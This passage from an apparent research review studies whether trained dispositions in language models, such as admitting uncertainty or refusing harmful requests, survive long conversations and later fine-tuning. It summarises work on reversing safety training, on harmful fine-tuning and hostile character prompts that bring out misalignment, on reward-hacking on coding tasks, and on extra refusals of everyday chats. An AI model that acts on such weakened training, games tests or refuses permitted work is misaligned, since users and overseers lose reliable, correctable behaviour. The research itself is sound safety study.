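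Each model then has 120 conversations of 400 exchanges each. At 250 tokens per exchange, each conversation comes to 100,000 tokens, which fits within the context limit of many open models. Forty conversations consist of practical requests, forty of a long bookkeeping task, and forty of emotional or philosophical talk, so that the effects of subject and length can be separated. The total is about 12 million tokens per model.

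After 1, 10, 50, 200 and 400 exchanges, the experimenter makes ten copies of each conversation and asks a different test question in each copy. The questions should be hard enough that the model gets about half of them right. This gives roughly 200 right and 200 wrong answers for each subject and length. If the model expresses doubt in 50% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, the 40-point gap has a margin of error of about 8 points, or somewhat more because ten questions share each conversation. The experiment could still detect a loss of half the gap.

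Several controls would help to explain any fading.

- **A prompted model.** The original model gets a system prompt, which the experimenter adjusts until its gap after one exchange matches that of a trained model. If the two then fade at the same rate, training has given the behaviour no extra duration.
- **Borrowed replies.** The trained model continues after 1, 5, 20 or 100 replies by the original model. This measures how the chance of returning to the trained behaviour changes with the number of lapses.
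- **One long document.** The model reads 100,000 tokens of unrelated text and then answers the test questions. If the gap shrinks as much as it does after 400 exchanges, the number of tokens matters more than the number of turns.
- **A return to ordinary work.** After an emotional conversation, the user makes ten practical requests before the test questions. A recovery would suggest that the subject had masked the disposition without removing it.
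- **A new frame.** The experimenter repeats the questions with a different stated purpose or a different name for the assistant, and changes nothing else.

The main result would be the share of the original gap that remains at each conversation length, for every dose that initially produced a clear gap. With invented numbers, 100 examples might produce a gap of 30 points after one exchange and 6 after 400, while 10,000 examples might produce gaps of 40 and 34. The small dose's gap would then be three-quarters the size of the large dose's after one exchange, but less than a fifth after 400. If every dose kept the same share of its gap, more examples would make the disposition stronger without making it last longer, and a developer who needs it to last should try different data first.

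## Whether a trained disposition survives further training

Developers train most assistants in several rounds, to add skills, adapt the model to a subject or correct a fault. A behaviour that fades during a later round may not return, unlike one that fades during a long conversation, which can return in the next.

Ji and colleagues' elasticity theory predicts that further training pulls a model back towards its pretraining. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong derive a formula for how fast further training changes a behaviour and examine what remains after the behaviour has gone.

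### What pushes a trained behaviour up or down

The formula tracks an alignment score p, the probability that the model's response belongs to a class the tester picks. The class can be refusals of harmful requests, positive film reviews or bad advice, so "alignment" here means agreement with the chosen class.

In the simplest case, which Huang and colleagues call the identity kernel, a response is a single token. Each possible response has a logit, the raw score behind its probability. A training step of size η moves that logit by η times the difference between how often the response occurs in the new data and how often the model already gives it. The alignment score then changes by

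Δp = η · p(1 − p) · [ (a − b)·d − p Σ aᵢ² + (1 − p) Σ bⱼ² ]

Here a is how the model divides its probability among the aligned responses, b is how it divides its probability among the other responses, and d is the distribution of responses in the new data.

The term (a − b)·d is the driving force. It is positive when the new data look more like the model's aligned responses than its other responses. The other two terms are the rebound force, which depends only on the model's current behaviour. The sum Σ aᵢ² measures narrowness, and is 1 if the model always gives the same aligned response and 1/10 if it gives ten different ones equally often.

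A small change in the log-odds of a behaviour changes its rate, p, by about p(1 − p) times as much. This factor is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%, so the same change in log-odds moves the first rate about 25 times as far. A behaviour that a model shows 99% of the time can therefore weaken for many training steps before a test that measures its rate detects the change. Measuring the log-odds directly avoids this problem.

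Narrow data make a change easier to reverse. For example, suppose two models each refuse 90% of harmful requests, one always with the same refusal and the other with ten refusals used equally often. For the remaining 10%, both models give five harmful answers equally often, and the new training data consist of those five answers in equal numbers.

| | One refusal | Ten refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowness, Σ aᵢ² | 1 | 0.1 |
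| Driving force | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Rebound force | −0.88 | −0.07 |
| Total | −1.08 | −0.27 |

On the same new data, the first model's log-odds of refusing fall four times as fast as the second's. The first model has a single refusal with a probability of 90%, so a training step lowers its logit by 0.9η. Each of the second model's refusals has a probability of 9%, so the same step lowers each logit by only 0.09η.

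In the simple formula, rebound reduces whatever the model now does most, good or bad. The formula has no term for the pretrained model, although the name "rebound" suggests a pull back to pretraining.

### From one token to a real network

For longer responses, Huang and colleagues add up the effect over every token position, where p is the chance that the response will end up aligned given the text so far. Early tokens matter more. The factor p(1 − p) explains this better than the reason Huang and colleagues suggest, since it is close to zero once a refusal is well under way, much as in Young's analysis. They suggest that short openings are individually more probable than long ones, but that can't be the whole reason, because the probabilities of all the possible openings of a given length add up to 1.

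For a real network, the analysis also needs a kernel, K, a table of how much a training step on one token in one text changes each logit in another. The narrowness of a model's refusals then becomes aᵀKa, which accounts for their similarity. If ten refusals are rewordings of one sentence, training may affect them almost identically, so that lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of the rest. The second model in the table would then lose most of its advantage. Variety should help only if the responses differ enough that training against one has less effect on the others.

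The theory assumes that the relative structure of K stays about the same throughout fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues cite evidence for this from short runs of supervised fine-tuning on base models, but say it's unclear whether it holds at industrial scale. The assumption doesn't cover pretraining, and they leave preference training and RL to future work. They also think that making alignment last may require changing a model so much that the theory no longer applies. If so, the theory mostly describes changes that are easy to reverse.

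### Reversing safety, bad advice and film reviews

Huang and colleagues tested these ideas on base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B, after a short round of training to follow instructions. Each stage of an experiment drew on 8,192 examples. In the safety experiment, the first stage taught safe responses to harmful requests and the second taught unsafe ones. In the emergent misalignment experiment, the first stage taught bad advice and the second good advice. The sentiment experiment used positive and then negative film reviews, or the reverse. (Qwen3 8B took no part in the safety experiment, because its released base model already had some safety training.)

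In all three cases, the second stage quickly returned the model to its original behaviour, no matter how long the first stage had lasted. Misalignment caused by bad advice was as easy to reverse as good behaviour, and a few steps of training on good advice removed most of it.

This doesn't yet show a rebound force, because the second stage trained the models on the opposite behaviour, and the driving force alone could explain the reversal. In a more informative experiment, the researchers trained models to refuse, using four datasets with the same harmful requests but different refusals. The first used the same sentence every time, the second used a random choice from ten stock sentences, the third used Qwen's own refusals, and the fourth used those refusals rewritten in ten styles, including playful, poetic and technical. They then trained each model either on harmful answers or on Alpaca,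 a general set of harmless instructions.

Models that had learned from narrower data lost their safety faster, even when the later data were harmless. The models compared started at the same safety rate, so a lower starting point doesn't explain the difference. Response length might explain it, as it largely did in Rao and colleagues' experiments with safe advice, because a refusal that Qwen writes for a particular request is probably longer than a stock sentence.

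### The second time is faster

In a third stage, Huang and colleagues trained the models on the first-stage data again. They started from the checkpoint where the behaviour had just returned to within half a percentage point of its original rate for safety and sentiment, and within three points for misalignment. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the behaviour came back, an effect they call rehearsal priming.

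The formula shows how two models with the same score can learn at different speeds. Suppose two models each give safe responses 10% of the time, and the training data contain a single refusal. The first model is untrained and spreads its 10% evenly over ten refusals, so only a tenth of its safe responses match the data. The second has learned the refusal and then unlearned it, and might still give that refusal in 70% of its safe responses. If both models divide the other 90% of their responses evenly among five harmful answers, the total force is 0.27 for the first model and 0.83 for the second, so the second learns about three times as fast at the start.

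Measurements on Gemma 2 2B partly support this explanation. The starting model gave the safe first-stage responses an average log-probability of −1.38 per token. After the reversal, in one of three runs, the average was −1.15 with a first stage of 128 steps and −1.04 with a first stage of 1,024.

The evidence that training on film reviews left a trace is less convincing. The log-probability rose by only about 0.02 as the first stage got longer. It was also higher than in the starting model, but much of that gap could come from the second stage, because negative reviews also teach a model what film reviews look like. A control trained only on the second stage would show how much of the gap that stage explains.

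### Was the behaviour ever lost?

On the usual analysis of dispositions, a model's disposition depends only on what it would do with its present weights. So if a behaviour disappears from the model's outputs and returns after a few training steps, the model didn't have the disposition in between. Similarly, someone who spoke Polish as a child and has forgotten it isn't disposed to answer in Polish, even if a month of lessons would bring it back.

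Huang and colleagues measured each score on one kind of prompt, but a tester has to try more than one kind before concluding that the behaviour is gone. If a changed prompt brings the behaviour back without further training, then the later training only masked the disposition.

Fast relearning, which psychologists call "savings", shows that the earlier training left a trace. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) notes that studies measure savings against different baselines, including the learner's earlier progress and a model that never had the training. The choice of baseline matters here, as it did in Jain and colleagues' letter-counting tests.

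Experiments with artificial grammars in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) suggest that the trace of earlier training can disappear too. Fine-tuning first suppressed some of the grammar's rules quickly, then changed the network more slowly. After the quick suppression, the network relearned most levels of the grammar much faster than a network starting from random weights, but it lost this advantage after the slow change. At the lowest level, relearning always took longer than learning from scratch, because the network first had to undo the suppression.

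The deleted rules were improbable throughout the later fine-tuning, but for part of that time the network still had most of what it needed to produce them. A test of outputs alone would have missed this. Such a trace is a risk for a developer who has removed a harmful tendency, since a little bad data could restore it. If the lost tendency was a useful one, such as admitting uncertainty, the trace doesn't help users until someone retrains the model.

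### Rewarding good traits in 5% of the training

Huang and colleagues studied supervised fine-tuning on one behaviour at a time. In June 2026, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues) tested whether RL on a range of good traits would have broader and more lasting effects.

The OpenAI researchers had a language model write conversations that each combined one of fifteen traits with one of twelve subjects, such as medicine, law or engineering. The traits included truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility, meaning openness to correction and shutdown. In one conversation, a user asks for a firmware update to 620 warehouse robots, many of them in use, so that their lights will look brighter for a visitor arriving in 50 minutes. Each conversation came with its own marking criteria. In the robot example, a good answer avoids a fleet-wide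 update and includes a way to undo any change.

One model's training data was 5% these conversations and 95% OpenAI's ordinary RL mixture. The comparison model started from the same point and trained with the same amount of compute on the ordinary mixture alone. On new conversations testing seven of the traits, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 and the comparison model scored 0.406.

It also did better on 44 of 53 outside evaluations, and the average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. On the 16 evaluations drawn from real use, it did better on 14, but the average gain was only 3.6 points.

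The health-only variant is a stricter test of breadth. The researchers replaced 5% of the ordinary data with health conversations that rewarded good behaviour, then tested the model on other subjects. It beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations, by an average of 11.3 points across all 19. On coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. A measure of general misalignment improved by 3.7 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.27). Training without health or science conversations also improved health scores.

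The improvements depended on the reward. Seven of ten representative evaluations improved significantly with the original reward, but none did when Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness instead. This fits the persona view, since rewarding careful behaviour in medicine seems to have led the model to take on a more careful character when answering questions about code.

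Some of the improvement came from refusing more. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of the prompts in the alignment evaluations, while the comparison model refused 13.2%. The trait-trained model also refused 2.7% of everyday chats, up from 1.5%. When the researchers kept only prompts that both models had answered, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, with an average gain of 0.110.

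However, seven of those twenty are the trait tests themselves. The average gain on the other thirteen is about 0.06. The gain on the scheming evaluation is 0.002, and the trait-trained model did very slightly worse on one of the deception tests. Refusals therefore don't explain the overall results, but they may explain most of the apparent progress on scheming.

### Hostile prompts and harmful fine-tuning

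Jagadeesh and colleagues then tried to make the model behave badly. First, they put a character description at the start of each conversation and ran five health and mental health evaluations.

| Prompt | Comparison model | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Careless medical adviser | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Character that gives unacceptable mental health answers | 0.184 | 0.423 |
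| Careful medical adviser | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The careless adviser lowered the comparison model's score by 0.251 points and the trait-trained model's by 0.119. The careful adviser raised both scores by about 0.09, so the training had not simply made the model ignore its prompt. This is good evidence on the context test, though the evaluations cover one of the subjects in the training data.

For the retraining test, the researchers fine-tuned models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice and measured how far their scores fell.

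| Evaluation | Fall in the model from before RL | Fall in the trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give bad medical advice, but the bad behavior spread much less in the trait-trained model. Its average score across the three broader evaluations fell by 0.26 points less than the other model's.

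The comparison has a serious weakness, which Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge. The other model here was one from before RL, not the one that had gone through the same amount of ordinary RL. A large amount of RL of any kind might make behaviour harder to dislodge, in which case the traits would deserve little of the credit. (*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes the baseline as matched for computation, which is true of the main experiments but not of this one.)

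The trait-trained model also learned the bad medical advice a little less thoroughly, which could explain why the two models differed on distant topics. In Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments, a small difference on the training topic could accompany a large difference on distant ones. Comparing the two models when their medical scores had fallen equally would control for this.

### Choosing which examples to train on

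A small amount of later fine-tuning, even on harmless data, can weaken a model's safety behaviour. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tried to limit this by leaving out the training examples that weaken it most.

The method scores each example by the size of its gradient, Gᵢ = ‖∇L(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)‖, which measures how strongly the example would change the weights. For each batch, it drops examples whose loss is more than one standard deviation from the average, then trains on the 20% of the batch whose gradient sizes are closest to the median. It needs no safety data.

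They trained three assistants on general instructions, maths, medical questions and reading comprehension, one after another. After each stage they checked how often the model gave an unsafe answer to a harmful request. These are the averages over the four stages:

| Model | All examples | Random selection | Selection by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% |
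| Qwen3 4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% |

Compared with ordinary training, performance on the new tasks was about the same for Llama and somewhat better for the two Qwen models. Training took 1.5 times as long. Random selection alone produced nearly half of the improvement in Llama and Qwen3, presumably because the models trained on fewer examples.

The examples with the largest gradients contained no harmful content and were mostly classification tasks and questions with very short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens, while the examples near the median averaged about 55. An assistant that has learned to write full answers has to change a lot to reply in one word. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients preserved safety even better, but lowered scores on the new tasks by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

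Bach and colleagues think that large-gradient examples trigger the elastic pull towards pretraining. Models trained on those examples did end up closer to the pretrained model's predictions. A simpler explanation is that larger updates disturb everything the model has learned. The researchers argue against this because limiting gradient size (clipping) reduced Qwen2.5's unsafe answers only to 31.2%. But their optimiser, AdamW, already rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients, so clipping may have barely changed the steps.

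### Ordinary training and deliberate reversal

Further training can weaken a disposition as a side effect of teaching something else, or it can aim to reverse the disposition by rewarding the opposite behaviour. In Huang and colleagues' terms, the driving force is weak in the first case and strongly negative in the second.

Results for ordinary training vary. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) trained several assistants on 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material, and all of them did worse on tests of values and safety. Models whose pretraining had included the desired character from the start still scored higher on values than the others, but were no better at resisting prompts designed to get around safety training. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples, just under 5% of the total, recovered most of the losses.

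In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), on the other hand, models were about as aligned after a further round of harmless training as they had been at the end of post-training. The researchers looked for a return to the levels seen after pretraining and found none. Some trained behaviour also survives later RL. *It's Just a Small Weapon* cites a report that the effect of training against scheming weakened only slightly under further RL for capabilities, and the benefit of Claude's document training lasted through RL on avoiding harm. However, the same paper says it is unclear whether character training survives RL in general.

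Some of this variation probably comes from the kind of data used in the later training. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) describes a comparison of general chat, helpfulness data and code, in which code did the least harm to safety. The suggested reason is that prompts about code have little in common with safety data inside the network. If so, the kernel K between the two would be small, and training on one would barely change the model's behavior on the other.

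A disposition that deliberate retraining can reverse may still be good enough for most purposes. Few developers will train their assistant on the opposite of what they want, though anyone who releases a model's weights has to expect that someone else will. Developers also need to be able to correct a disposition that turns out badly, so complete resistance to retraining would be a fault. Jagadeesh and colleagues likewise warn against locking in a character that people later regret.

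### A fair retraining test

The models compared in a retraining test should differ only in the training that produced the disposition. They should start the later training with the same score, or, if that is impossible, the tester should report changes in log-odds. Otherwise a model that shows the disposition 99% of the time will seem more resistant to retraining than one at 80%, simply because a small change in log-odds changes a probability p in proportion to p(1 − p), which is smaller at 99%.

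Every model being compared should get the same later training, with the same examples in the same order and the same answer lengths, optimiser settings and trainable weights. Stopping when every model has learned the new task equally well isn't enough, because the training settings also affect how much a model forgets. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained small English models on Spanish until they reached the same loss. The models trained at a lower learning rate needed more steps but forgot less English. Two teams using different learning rates could therefore train the same model on the same data to the same loss and disagree about whether its disposition survived.

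The comparison model should have had as much earlier training as the model with the disposition. The harmful fine-tuning experiment at OpenAI had no such comparison model. A test of relearning also needs a second control, a model that never had the disposition but goes through the same later training and starts the relearning with the same score.

For the model that should admit uncertainty, the tester could begin with two versions that both hedge 40 percentage points more often on wrong answers than on right ones. The tester trains one copy of each version on 5,000 customer-service replies and another on the original medical questions with only confident answers, then measures how many training tokens it takes to halve the 40-point gap. In a hypothetical result, one version's gap might still be 35 points after all the customer-service replies but fall to 20 points within 50 steps of training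 on the confident medical answers. A developer could reasonably prefer that version to one that changed little under either kind of training, since its honesty would survive ordinary updates and the developer could still correct it.
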